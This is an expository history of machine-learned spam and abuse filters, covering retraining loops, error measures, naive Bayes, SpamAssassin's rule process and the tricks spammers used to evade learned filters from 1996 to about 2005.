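# Spam, fraud and content-moderation filters: three decades of retraining against people who adapt

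## The retraining loop and how to tell whether it converges

Email spam filters, payment-fraud detectors and content-moderation systems sort items into acceptable and abusive. Since the 1990s, engineers have built many of them with machine learning. People label past items, and a program finds measurable properties that separate the two kinds. Unlike a program that reads handwritten postcodes, these systems face people who try to evade them. A spammer whose messages stop arriving rewrites them. The operator then retrains the program on the rewritten messages and releases it again, and this cycle has continued for three decades.

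Repeated retraining might converge on a filter that no longer needs changing, or it might hold abuse at a roughly constant level for as long as someone keeps paying for the work. Email is a good example for defining the terms, partly because spam is easy to collect and share, whereas companies seldom release their records of fraud.

### Filters and their errors

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication meant for an indiscriminate target, "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery", so the definition itself includes an opponent. Legitimate mail is called ham. People do not always agree on which is which. In one study that Cormack cites, Hotmail users mislabelled about 3% of a sample of their own incoming messages, so some of a filter's measured error may come from labelling mistakes.

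The core of a spam filter is a classifier, which in the systems covered here is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes. It uses features, which are measurable properties of a message such as a word, the sender's address or a malformed date. Most classifiers combine the features into a single score, then compare that score with a threshold to make a decision.

SpamAssassin, a long-running open-source filter that volunteers maintain, publishes the scores it uses to classify mail. Apache SpamAssassin's *50 scores*, a file from a 2013 release, assigns points to hundreds of rules, and by default a message that reaches 5.0 points counts as spam. In the simplest configuration, the rule for "Dear friend" carries 2.683 points and the rule for a money-back promise 2.910, so a message that triggers both scores 5.593. A sender who drops either phrase falls below 3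 and gets through if nothing else in the message looks suspicious. A perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts weights to reduce errors, set most of these scores using mail that volunteers had sorted.

A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter blocks, and a false negative is an abusive item that it lets through. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a week, 800 of them spam. The filter catches 95% of the spam and blocks one in 200 legitimate messages. Now suppose spammers double their output while nothing else changes.

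| | First week | Spam doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Spam sent | 800 | 1,600 |
| Spam caught | 760 | 1,520 |
| Spam in the inbox (false negatives) | 40 | 80 |
| Ham sent | 200 | 200 |
| Ham blocked (false positives) | 1 | 1 |
| Spam as a share of the inbox | 17% | 29% |

The catch rate is the same in both weeks, but the user sees twice as much spam in the second. To keep the number of spam messages that get through at 40, the filter would have to catch 97.5%. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is even less useful, because a program that blocked everything would score 80% in the first week and 89% in the second.

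Both error rates also depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so researchers often report 1-AUC, the chance that a filter wrongly ranks a random ham message as more spam-like than a random spam message. With 800 spam and 200 ham messages, there are 160,000 pairs. If the ham message has the higher score in 160 of them, 1-AUC is 0.1%, which Cormack gives as a typical order of magnitude. The measure does not change when spam merely becomes more common, so it is useful for comparing filters but a poor guide to what users experience.

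### From a missed message to a new release

The loop begins when an operator deploys a filter and observes the results. In the usual setup, as Cormack describes it, the filter sends mail it classifies as legitimate (ham) to the inbox and mail it classifies as spam to a quarantine folder, and users may report mistakes in either place. They read the inbox regularly but check the quarantine irregularly or never, so they are much more likely to report missed spam than lost ham. An operator who learns only from complaints will therefore underestimate how much ham the filter loses relative to the spam it misses.

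Someone must then label each message correctly, which is slow. The label delay, the time between a decision and learning whether it was right, limits how quickly the filter can respond. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the older procedure relied on about 15 volunteers and roughly a million hand-sorted messages, which were occasionally checked for obvious mistakes but otherwise taken on trust. Some spammers also attack the labeling step by writing messages to poison a learning filter, meaning to mislead it with examples that teach it the wrong thing.

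Retraining can mean refitting the weights of existing features, adding new ones, or both. A SpamAssassin developer puts a proposed rule in a sandbox, and volunteers' machines run it nightly over their recent spam and ham. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* preserves early criteria from 2005, which required a new rule to match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of ham, with a ratio of spam to total hits of at least 0.95. Rules that pass go out to users. Testing and scoring a set of rules once took about four weeks. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* documents a later nightly job that used the previous day's accuracy figures to pick which rules to publish.

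In the next round, old rules drop out as new ones come in. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* lists a last stage in which a rule stops being good enough, through "the normal attrition process for antispam rules". The 2013 score file still contains many such rules with a score of 0, including FB_L0AN and FB_P1LL, whose names suggest words misspelt with digits. Presumably spammers had switched to other spellings.

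### What changes between rounds

A filter can get worse even when no one is trying to beat it. Fawcett argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a Hewlett-Packard Laboratories paper, that researchers had wrongly treated spam as a fixed text-sorting problem, and used mail from 2002 to show how much of the problem changes.

The proportion of spam in email changes over time. Fawcett knew of no public mailbox with messages in chronological order, so he combined another man's spam archive, which averaged 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail, about 12 a week. Spam made up between about 67% and 99% of the weekly total. The exact range is weak evidence, because no real person received that mixture and archives of this kind tend to attract more spam than an ordinary account does. But the proportion also varied widely in Kristian Eide's mail, which he used to compare several filters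 for a month. His daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Fawcett calculated that if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, Eide's range covers nearly half of all the conditions under which one might compare two classifiers. Which of two filters performs better could therefore change from week to week, even if the filters themselves stay the same.

Topics also come and go. Fawcett tested which words appeared in a given week significantly more often than their yearly average. In week 18 of 2002, "nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" surged together, the vocabulary of a scam that asks for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" briefly flooded mailboxes, and few of the terms specific to that campaign remained predictive afterwards. A new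 product is enough to cause concept drift, a change over time in the data a classifier sees that makes what it learned fit less well. Some of this drift reverses, so a filter that has kept last December's examples is better prepared for the next December.

Adversarial drift is concept drift that opponents cause by reacting to the filter. Spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", inserted invisible HTML comments inside the word "click", and padded messages with common English words to mislead filters that counted words. Filter writers responded by stripping out the stray punctuation and counting it as further evidence of spam. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a recent example, an August 2026 message that posed as a German payment reminder and got past many commercial filters. It had no attachment, its sender passed authentication, and its link led to a page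 that checked the visitor's browser and time zone before forwarding anyone, so a simple automatic scanner would probably have found nothing wrong.

A chart of errors over time can look the same whether spammers are adapting to the filter or the mail is changing for other reasons. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors signal that the data have changed without showing whether the model's own predictions caused the change. The paper proposes a detector that does separate the two, though its trials used generated data and three data sets into which the researchers had introduced the effect themselves. The distinction matters because retraining on new examples may deal with a burst of Christmas offers permanently, or at least until the next year, but it gives an evasive spammer a reason to change again.

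### Lost mail as a limit on every patch

An operator could stop every evasion by blocking all mail, but the harm from false positives rules this out. A missed spam message is usually a slight irritation (phishing and viruses are the exceptions), whereas a lost legitimate message may be a job offer or, in Cormack's example, a spouse's request to come home right away. According to Fawcett, Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail argued that even a few such losses defeat the purpose of filtering, because users then have to check the spam folder themselves.

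Product tests penalize blocking legitimate mail (ham) more heavily than missing spam. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) tested products on about 101,000 spam and 1,061 ham messages. A product's final score is its catch rate minus five times a weighted false positive rate, and certification requires at least 98. Coro caught 99.758% of the spam but blocked four ham messages, which lowered its score to 97.884. Zoho Mail caught 99.119%, missing more than three times as much spam as Coro, but passed with 98.651 because it blocked only one ham message. The difference between four errors and one in 1,061 messages could easily be chance. Measuring such rare errors takes a lot of ham, which people are reluctant to share because it is private.

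On 11 April 2026, SpamAssassin's nightly scoring run had only 66,682 ham (legitimate) messages, short of the 100,000 it requires. The run stopped and no rule update went out, which also held back bug fixes unrelated to the shortage. Hardin's *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* explains the failure and proposes keeping the old scores when a run fails to produce new ones.

Developers differ in how much risk they will take with a patch. Mason's script in *Bug 5174* (2006) generated rules that matched 6% of spam with no false positives on the test mail, and Mason wanted to keep any rule with a single false positive out of the updates. Whole filters do not meet that standard. The target for the 2013 scores was roughly one false positive in 2,500 ham messages. Apache's *stats set1*, a summary from August 2021, lists 1,222 false positives among some 229,000 ham messages, or about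 one in 188, while 12.5% of the spam still got through. The 2013 and 2021 figures may reflect different settings, but a filter with the 2021 error rates has little room to tighten its threshold.

Large providers have the same trouble on a larger scale. From 5 to 12 February 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantined legitimate business mail because of an updated rule about web links, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, according to Microsoft's incident notice *EX1227432* (2026). In November, another update to its spam rules made Outlook.com and Hotmail refuse legitimate messages for most of a weekend. *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (Heaton, 2026) reports that independent tests traced the refusals to senders who had not published a DMARC record, a public setting that tells receivers how to check a domain's mail. The servers bounced the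 messages, so recipients could not find them even in a spam folder, as Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* noted. Microsoft rolled the update back. Withdrawing a patch leaves the original evasion open, but testing more before release gives spammers more time to use a trick that works.

### Four yardsticks for convergence

Claims that filters are "winning" or "losing" often rest on different measurements. Four are worth keeping apart.

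Several research groups have measured how quickly an unchanged filter's performance decays by training a filter, freezing it, and running it on progressively later mail. The faster the decay, the faster conditions are changing from those the filter was trained on. A filter that needed no further work would show no decay in this test. Many published evaluations cannot detect decay. Cormack points out that tenfold cross-validation, a common procedure that repeatedly trains on nine tenths of a collection and tests on the remaining tenth, assumes that spam does not change over time.

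An operator can tell whether it is keeping up by measuring its retrained filter's error, year after year, on mail that arrived after the latest training. The best products have done well by this measure. By late 2025 Bitdefender had gone ten years without losing the higher VBSpam certification, which requires a catch rate of at least 99.5% and no blocked legitimate mail. Yet in the same round of testing, a campaign of fake Office 365 renewal notices got past most of the products during the two hours and twenty minutes it was active. Such a short campaign barely changes a catch rate calculated over 100,000 messages.

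The harm that reaches people depends on the catch rate, the volume, and what each item does. For content platforms, the closest measure is prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules, which the operator estimates from a sample. Prevalence still leaves out severity. A filter that misses forty advertisements for watches has the same number of false negatives as one that misses forty convincing requests for a bank password.

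Keeping error steady takes labelling, engineering and computing, and the filter also destroys some legitimate items. At SpamAssassin, volunteers do much of the work, and the filter's accuracy depends directly on how many people contribute to the nightly checks, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs*. If the work and losses grow every year while error stays flat, the operator is sacrificing more each year to keep pace.

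### An illustration: settling without finishing

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a filter can reach a steady level without ever being finished. Let u be the share of abuse that gets through in one round. Retraining removes a fraction r of that share, and opponents then move a share s of all abuse to tricks that the new filter misses. So

next u = (1 − r)u + s.

Suppose half of all abuse gets through at first, so the leak u is 0.50. Each round of retraining removes a fraction r = 0.8 of the leak, and opponents' new tricks then add s = 0.04. In the first round, retraining cuts the leak to 0.10 and the new tricks raise it to 0.14. The next two rounds bring it to 0.068 and 0.054, and it eventually settles at 0.05. In general, the leak stops changing when retraining removes as much as opponents add, so ru = s and u = s/r. If opponents add nothing (s = 0), the leak falls from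 0.50 to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.004, and continues towards zero.

With the leak steady at 0.05, the yearly error figures would look like those of a finished system, even though retraining still removes 0.04 each round and opponents add it back. If the operator stopped retraining while opponents carried on, the leak would rise to 0.09 and then 0.13. Better retraining would help little from here, since even r = 1, the removal of every known trick, leaves a leak of 0.04. More frequent retraining would help more. If the operator retrains twice as often while opponents find new tricks at the same rate over time, s falls to 0.02 per round and the leak settles at 0.025, provided that labels and ham tests can keep up.

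Because u is a share, the model does not register a doubling of volume. It omits false positives, so nothing in it stops an operator from choosing r = 1. It assumes that correct labels arrive in time and that old tricks do not return after operators retire the rules against them. It also does not account for displacement, the movement of abuse from a defended channel to a less defended one.

The most serious omission is that s may depend on the filter. Cormack notes that evaluators commonly make assumptions about whether a filter affects the sender, and expects a filter's market share to influence the design of spam. Suppose an operator doubles r from 0.4 to 0.8. If s stays at 0.04, the leak halves from 0.10 to 0.05. If spammers respond by doubling s to 0.08, the leak stays at 0.10 even though both sides are working harder. A filter could also lower s. Cormack estimates that spam is profitable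 even when only one recipient in ten thousand responds, but a filter that pushed responses below the break-even point might persuade some senders to give up. Theorists have proved that retraining converges under certain conditions even when the data change in response to the model, but only measurement can establish how s behaves in a real mail system.

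## The first learned spam filters, 1996 to 2002

Before filters learned from examples, people wrote the rules by hand. Microsoft Outlook 2000 came with 58 such rules. One looked for messages whose body contained ",000", "!!" and a dollar sign together. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested the rules on one researcher's mail. The rules caught 39% of the spam, or 53% when changed to ignore capitalization.

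In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that a rule matching only the word "click" would catch 79.7% of his saved spam, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months adding similar rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that commercial products left users to write their own rules and keep adjusting them as junk mail changed, which was tedious and led to mistakes. They also objected that a rule usually gives a yes or a no, without a degree of confidence. An operator who fears losing mail more than receiving spam needs to know how likely a message is to be spam.

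Brightmail, a San Francisco company founded in 1998, moved rule-writing from users to a central staff. *Apparatus and method for controlling delivery of unsolicited electronic mail*, by its founder, Sunil Paul, describes planting decoy addresses in newsgroups, chat rooms and web pages where spammers collected names. One suggested address began with "Aardvark", to place it near the top of an alphabetical mailing list so that it would receive each mailing early. A control centre would read whatever arrived, extract the source and alert mail servers, whose filters would then block further mail from that source.

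A decoy address belongs to nobody, so any mail it receives is unsolicited and needs no labelling. ClickZ's *Brightmail 4.0 Cracks Down on Spam*, apparently from autumn 2002, reports that the company was sending out updates every five or ten minutes. Spammers were already varying their messages to defeat matching. Brightmail's spokeswoman told Datamation that its software stripped out the random characters and grouped what remained into "attacks", so that staff could write rules against each one. However, decoys receive no legitimate mail, so they cannot show how much of it a new rule will block. Staff working around the clock checked for that, and the company put its false positives at one in 100,000. It charged businesses $5 to $15 per employee per year.

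Meanwhile, spam was increasing quickly. Brightmail estimated in August 2001 that 8% of all email was spam, according to the campaign group CAUCE. ClickZ reported that Brightmail's chief executive said 38% of the 3.1 billion messages the company processed in September, apparently of 2002, were spam. The two figures may cover different sets of mail.

### Naive Bayes in three words

The alternative to writing rules was to count words. *Spam*, Brunton's 2013 history, traces this approach to ifile, a program that Jason Rennie released in 1996. It sorted a user's mail into folders and could discard junk. One person could do all the retraining at home. Rennie's *I file with ifile* explains that if the program misfiled a spam message, the user could move it and run a command that removed the message from one folder's records and added it to the other's.

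Rennie's program used naive Bayes, the method behind most of the early learned filters. From mail that someone has already sorted, the program estimates how often each word appears in spam and how often in ham. For a new message with words w₁ to wₙ, it calculates two products:

S = P(spam) × P(w₁ | spam) × … × P(wₙ | spam)

H = P(ham) × P(w₁ | ham) × … × P(wₙ | ham)

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(w₁ | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word w₁. The probability that the message is spam is then S / (S + H).

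Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains three words that the program has counted. The numbers here are invented.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it |
|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 5% |
| money | 30% | 3% |
| meeting | 1% | 20% |

S is 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.0006. H is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.20, or 0.00015. The probability of spam is 0.0006 / 0.00075, or 80%. Without "meeting" it would be 98.8%. One ordinary word offsets much of the evidence from the other two, which is why padding spam with such words can work.

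The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the word probabilities as if words occurred independently within each class. But "free" and "money" often appear together in spam, so the program partly counts the same evidence twice and produces probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The ranking of messages can still be good when the probabilities are poor, and in practice the method worked surprisingly well.

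### The 1998 experiments

Sahami was at Stanford and the other three researchers, Susan Dumais, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, were at Microsoft Research. Their filter recorded only whether each feature was present or absent, and absence also counted as evidence. They dropped words that appeared fewer than three times, then ranked the remaining features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing about one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature X and the class C (junk or legitimate), it is the sum, over every combination of values, of

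P(X, C) × log [P(X, C) / (P(X) × P(C))].

A word equally common in junk and legitimate mail scores zero. Sahami and colleagues kept the 500 highest-scoring features, a number that gave reliable results in early trials. The filter blocked a message only if its calculated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. The researchers did not believe that naive Bayes produced very accurate probabilities, but they judged the threshold reasonable after looking at the values.

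The researchers had 1,789 messages, of which 1,578 were junk. They trained the filter on the first 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later, which made this a better test than many that followed. They tried words alone, then added about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "be over 21", and finally about 20 other features, most of them from a short brainstorming meeting. These features included the sender's type of domain, the time of arrival, whether the message had attachments, and the share of symbols in the subject line.

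In the results below, junk precision is the share of blocked messages that were junk, and junk recall is the share of junk the filter blocked. The published percentages fit a test set of 175 junk and 76 legitimate messages, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

| Features | Junk precision | Junk recall | Legitimate mail blocked | Junk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.1% | 94.3% | 5 | 10 |
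| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 4 | 10 |
| Words, phrases and other features | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0 | 3 |

The perfect precision in the last row comes from a test with only 76 legitimate messages. A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of blocking none of those 76.

The largest improvement came from features that senders could easily change. Junk mail mostly arrived at night, seldom carried attachments and almost never came from university addresses. By 2013, as Brunton points out, these signs had become useless or misleading. Spammers were attaching viruses and other files, and they could forge a university address or take over a real one.

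To give the filter more detail, Sahami and colleagues divided junk into pornographic and other kinds and trained it on three classes instead of two. Junk recall fell from 94.2% to 77.0%, and precision also fell. They blamed this mainly on having fewer examples to learn each class from.

They then tested the filter on one person's complete mail, since saved mail omits the many legitimate messages that people delete after reading them once. The filter was trained on 2,593 messages that this user had received over a year, and it classified all 222 that arrived in the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages, or 80%, and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that someone had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam", and the other two were news-service stories about hype in the search-engine industry. The researchers decided that the user would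 have lost nothing important and concluded that the technology was mature enough for deployment.

The trial used a different mailbox with a far lower proportion of junk, and one week is too short to reveal a trend, so the fall in recall from 98.3% to 80% does not measure how much the filter decayed over time.

### What a lost message costs

If blocking one legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting one spam message through, a filter should block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds λ / (1 + λ). A threshold of 99.9% therefore corresponds to a λ of 999. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues examined in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* whether naive Bayes was good enough for a user with that preference.

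They compared the filter with having no filter at all, using what they called the total cost ratio:

total cost ratio = all spam received / (λ × ham blocked + spam missed).

A ratio below 1 means the user would do better to delete the spam by hand. By this measure the real-use trial of 1998 went badly. Without a filter, the user would have had 45 junk messages to delete. With it, 9 junk messages were missed and 3 legitimate ones were lost. Counting each lost message as 999 missed ones gives a total of 3,006, and a ratio of about 0.015. Sahami and colleagues could call the trial a success only because they examined the three lost messages and decided they did not matter.

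The mail used for the 1998 results was private, so outsiders could not check the results on it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues released a public test set, Ling-Spam, with 481 spam messages that one of them had received and 2,412 legitimate messages from a moderated mailing list about linguistics. They tried three values of λ, which sets how many times as bad it is to block a legitimate message as to let a spam message through. The value 999 represents a system that deletes blocked mail unseen. The value 9 represents a system that returns a blocked message to its sender, who can resend it to a private address after answering a simple riddle, such as naming the capital of France. The value 1 represents the same system when the user does not care about the sender's extra work.

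The best total cost ratios were 5.66 for λ = 1 and 3.94 for λ = 9, so the filter was useful when senders had a way to recover lost mail. For λ = 999 the ratio exceeded 1 only when the filter used exactly 300 words, reduced each word to its base form and learned from all the available training mail. That setting happened to block no legitimate messages. Even a filter that caught all 481 spam messages would score only 481/999, or 0.48, if it blocked one legitimate message. The researchers doubted that anyone could find the right setting in advance, and concluded that the filter was not safe to use if nobody checked what it deleted.

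Ling-Spam probably made the task too easy. Brunton observes that a linguistics list contains no shop receipts, love letters or short notes about appointments, so its legitimate mail is unusually easy to tell from spam. For their comparison with Outlook, Androutsopoulos and colleagues instead used 1,099 personal messages, replacing every word with a number so they could publish the collection without exposing anyone's correspondence. At λ = 9, naive Bayes reached a ratio of 2.83, against 1.40 for Outlook's patterns. At λ = 999, both ratios were far below 1.

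Naive Bayes clearly outperformed Outlook's keyword patterns on that mailbox, but it had the advantage of training on the user's own mail. Both evaluations also used tenfold cross-validation with old and new mail mixed, so they don't measure how well a filter handles spam that arrives after it is trained.

### Graham's plan

Graham's August 2002 essay made the method popular. He later told USENIX that he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to write. The essay included working code and reached programmers through widely read websites, and within days volunteers were building on it. Brunton thinks this informal style helped it spread when the academic papers had not.

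Graham's program broke each message into tokens, which are words or other short strings, including those in the technical headers and the formatting code. He had about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. For each token, let b be its number of appearances in the spam and g twice its number in the ham. The token's spam probability was

p = (b / number of spam messages) / (b / number of spam messages + g / number of ham messages),

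kept between 0.01 and 0.99. The doubling biased the filter against false positives. A token that appeared 200 times in the spam and 20 times in the ham would score 0.91 without it and 0.83 with it. Graham chose this correction, like several of the other numbers, by trial and error.

For a new message, the program took the 15 tokens with spam probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined those probabilities much as in the three-word example. It didn't adjust for how common spam was, because the proportion in Graham's own mail changed from hour to hour. Tokens the program had never seen got a probability of 0.4, and a message counted as spam if its combined probability was above 0.9. The counts also revealed evidence Graham would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

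Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives in about 4,000 legitimate emails. A sequel, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), described an improved version that treated "free" in a subject line as a different token from "free" in the body, and distinguished capital from lowercase letters. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003 it missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. It had also blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, not counting a few he considered borderline. He did not trust that figure, partly because the sample was so small. The older version would have let through one of the five, a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals.

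These error rates are far lower than those of the academic papers, but Graham, who wrote the filter, measured them on his own mail, which he sorted himself. He received a lot of email about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. He wanted every user to have a filter trained on his or her own mail. This would catch more spam and stop spammers from adjusting a message until it passed a copy of the filter on their own computers. Fixed filters already had that weakness. Graham mentions a company that would run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would block it.

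Graham also gave a reason to expect the contest to end. He argued that a learning filter would adapt along with the spam, whereas most anti-spam techniques had acted like pesticides that breed resistant insects. A word misspelt to dodge a keyword rule would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Spammers could disguise almost everything except the sales pitch. To get past a filter trained on someone's ordinary mail, they would have to stop sounding like salesmen. Graham expected the surviving spam to consist of a bland sentence and a link, and few people to respond to it.

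The economics seemed to favour Graham, who put the lowest price of sending a million messages at about $200 and the response rate at 15 per million at best, or roughly $13 per response. A filter that stopped 95% of spam would raise this to about $267, which he thought few spammers could afford. He predicted that with good enough filters "the spammers will actually stop sending it", which would end the need to keep retraining filters against them.

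That conclusion depends on who has the filters. People who install a filter themselves probably don't buy from spam, so the spammer loses few sales until mail providers turn filters on for everybody. It also depends on the cost of sending. A spammer who can send twenty times as many messages for the same $200 reaches as many people as before.

Some of the spam that got past Graham's own filter was an early sign of how spammers might adapt. Of the four messages it missed in the month to January 2003, two happened to use words common in his legitimate mail, and a third exploited an insecure web form to get innocent headers. The fourth was of a kind he had predicted, a friendly note asking him to look at the sender's newly finished homepage, which advertised pornography. He was also having trouble with sales pitches written in ordinary language and disguised as personal notes from women. One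 such message a month hardly mattered, and Graham thought they must get few responses or everyone would be sending them. But he wrote that "spammers haven't yet made a serious effort to spoof statistical filters", and asked what would happen when they did.

### Microsoft's first filter

Microsoft had the method well before Graham's essay. Heckerman led the company's first work on learned spam filters in 1997, according to Microsoft (2003), and in June 1998 the company applied for a patent naming Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (1999) as inventors. The research took years to reach Outlook. According to ITPro Today's *Outlook 2003’s Junk E-mail Filter*, Outlook 2002 still relied on standard rules, and Outlook 2003 was the first version to replace them with a filter based on the company's text-analysis research.

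Microsoft had 20 users collect their email and label it by hand, then used this collection to train the first learned filter it shipped. Engineers did not update the filter for many months. One small round of labelling was enough because words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam throughout that time.

Spammers had little reason to avoid those words while few recipients had a filter that counted them. Nearly all the tests from 1998 to early 2003 likewise used spam from people who were not yet trying to defeat a learned filter. The tests are good evidence that word counts can separate spam from legitimate mail, and Microsoft's experience suggests that ordinary changes in topic degraded a filter only slowly. But spammers were ignoring that filter, so its slow decay could not predict how long one would last once they began to study it. As learned filters spread, spammers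 worked out which words to drop and which harmless ones to add. Microsoft had to gather far more mail and retrain much more often, and at Hotmail it came to rely on labels from more than 100,000 volunteers a day.

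## Spammers adapt and retraining becomes continuous, 2002 to 2008

Some spammers responded to learned filters within months of Graham's essay. John Graham-Cumming's *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) lists eleven of their tricks, with countermeasures for most of them in POPFile, the free naive Bayes filter he wrote. In *So Far, So Good* (August 2003), Graham reduced the tricks to two kinds, adding more innocent words and using fewer incriminating ones. Spammers were trying both, but neither was working on Graham's mail yet, and his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

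### Words the filter could not read

A filter has to extract words from a message before it can count them, and many of the early tricks exploited that step. Much spam was written in HTML, the code used for web pages. A spammer could put an invisible comment in the middle of "millionaire", so that the recipient saw the whole word while the filter counted "milli" and "onaire", which were of little use in identifying spam. POPFile deleted the comments and rejoined the pieces, but an empty pair of formatting tags split a word just as well, and by 2004 spammers were also using zero-width images. One message arranged its text in a table of narrow columns, so that a person reading across saw the message while a program reading down each column extracted only fragments.

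Other spammers wrote "M O R T G A G E", replaced letters with digits or added accents. The filter POPFile rejoined letters separated by a repeated character. In *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, Sharma and Lewis of the filtering company Proofpoint pointed out that a word can be misspelled in endless ways, and that developers can add each misspelling to a filter's features only after it has arrived in spam. One way to avoid this lag was to restore the normal spelling before classifying the message.

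HTML also lets a sender write a letter as a number, such as 101 for "e". Mail programs display the letter, but decoding complicated HTML took more computing than a busy server could spare, so filters missed words written this way. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, used this trick. Legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters, so the encoding itself was a good sign of spam. Spammers abandoned the trick shortly after Microsoft and others began detecting it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%.

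Over the same period, the share of Hotmail's spam that broke up words with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could break up a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect, so a filter patched against one could still miss others. Graham-Cumming, by then at the security company Sophos, examined 28 million spam messages that its decoy addresses had received between July 2003 and April 2004. His *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004) shows the use of HTML comments declining. Hotmail's figure includes other tags, so spammers may have been moving from comments to less familiar tags, although Hotmail and the decoy addresses may also have received different spam.

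Hotmail's spam was becoming more elaborate. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft reported that the average message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 about a year later, according to conference notes published by Apache (2004). One trick, adding links to respectable websites, was absent from the 2003 sample and present in 10% of the later one. Graham-Cumming found that messages with no tricks were also becoming more common, though about 80% of spam still had at least one. He thought some spammers had realized the tricks made their mail easier to spot, much as Graham had predicted.

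### Adding innocent words

Innocent words exploit the step at which a filter combines its evidence. Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each word has a weight:

weight of w = log [P(w | spam) / P(w | ham)].

In the earlier three-word example, "free" has a weight of 2.08, "money" 2.30 and "meeting" −3.00. They add up to 1.39, which corresponds to the 80% probability of spam. Adding another word with the same weight as "meeting" would lower the sum to −1.61 and the probability to 17%.

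Spammers often hid the extra words, for example by writing them in white on a white background or by putting a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a meaningless tag that browsers ignored. One message had a plain-text version about farm rents and an HTML version that advertised mortgages. Graham-Cumming's rule was that a filter should ignore whatever the user cannot see. By 2004 spammers were getting round such checks with malformed colour codes that Internet Explorer still displayed as colours. A filter that recognised only correct codes could miss the hidden text.

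A spammer also had to know which words to add. Graham had argued in December 2002 that the most innocent words, such as the names of friends and terms from work, differ for each recipient, so spammers could not guess them. Graham-Cumming tested this on POPFile and presented the results in 2004. As he recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens a message, and used the results to train a second filter on which words had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

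Those words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a hotel in Berkshire. The words might not work against anyone else's filter, and the spammer gets no reports if the recipient's mail program refuses to load remote images.

A filter shared by millions of people is a better target, because one list of words can help spam reach all of them. Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research studied shared filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 from the first week of May. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, also called logistic regression, which adjusts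 all the word weights together to fit the labels. At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped a little, but it usually took about a thousand or more to get half of the spam through. The best method without access to the filter was to add words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in public collections of spam.

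An attacker who could send test messages did much better. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes words one at a time until the verdict flips, which produces a message that is only barely spam. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets the message delivered is a good one. A longer version compares the good words with spammy ones to find which good words have the largest weights.

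| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without testing | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

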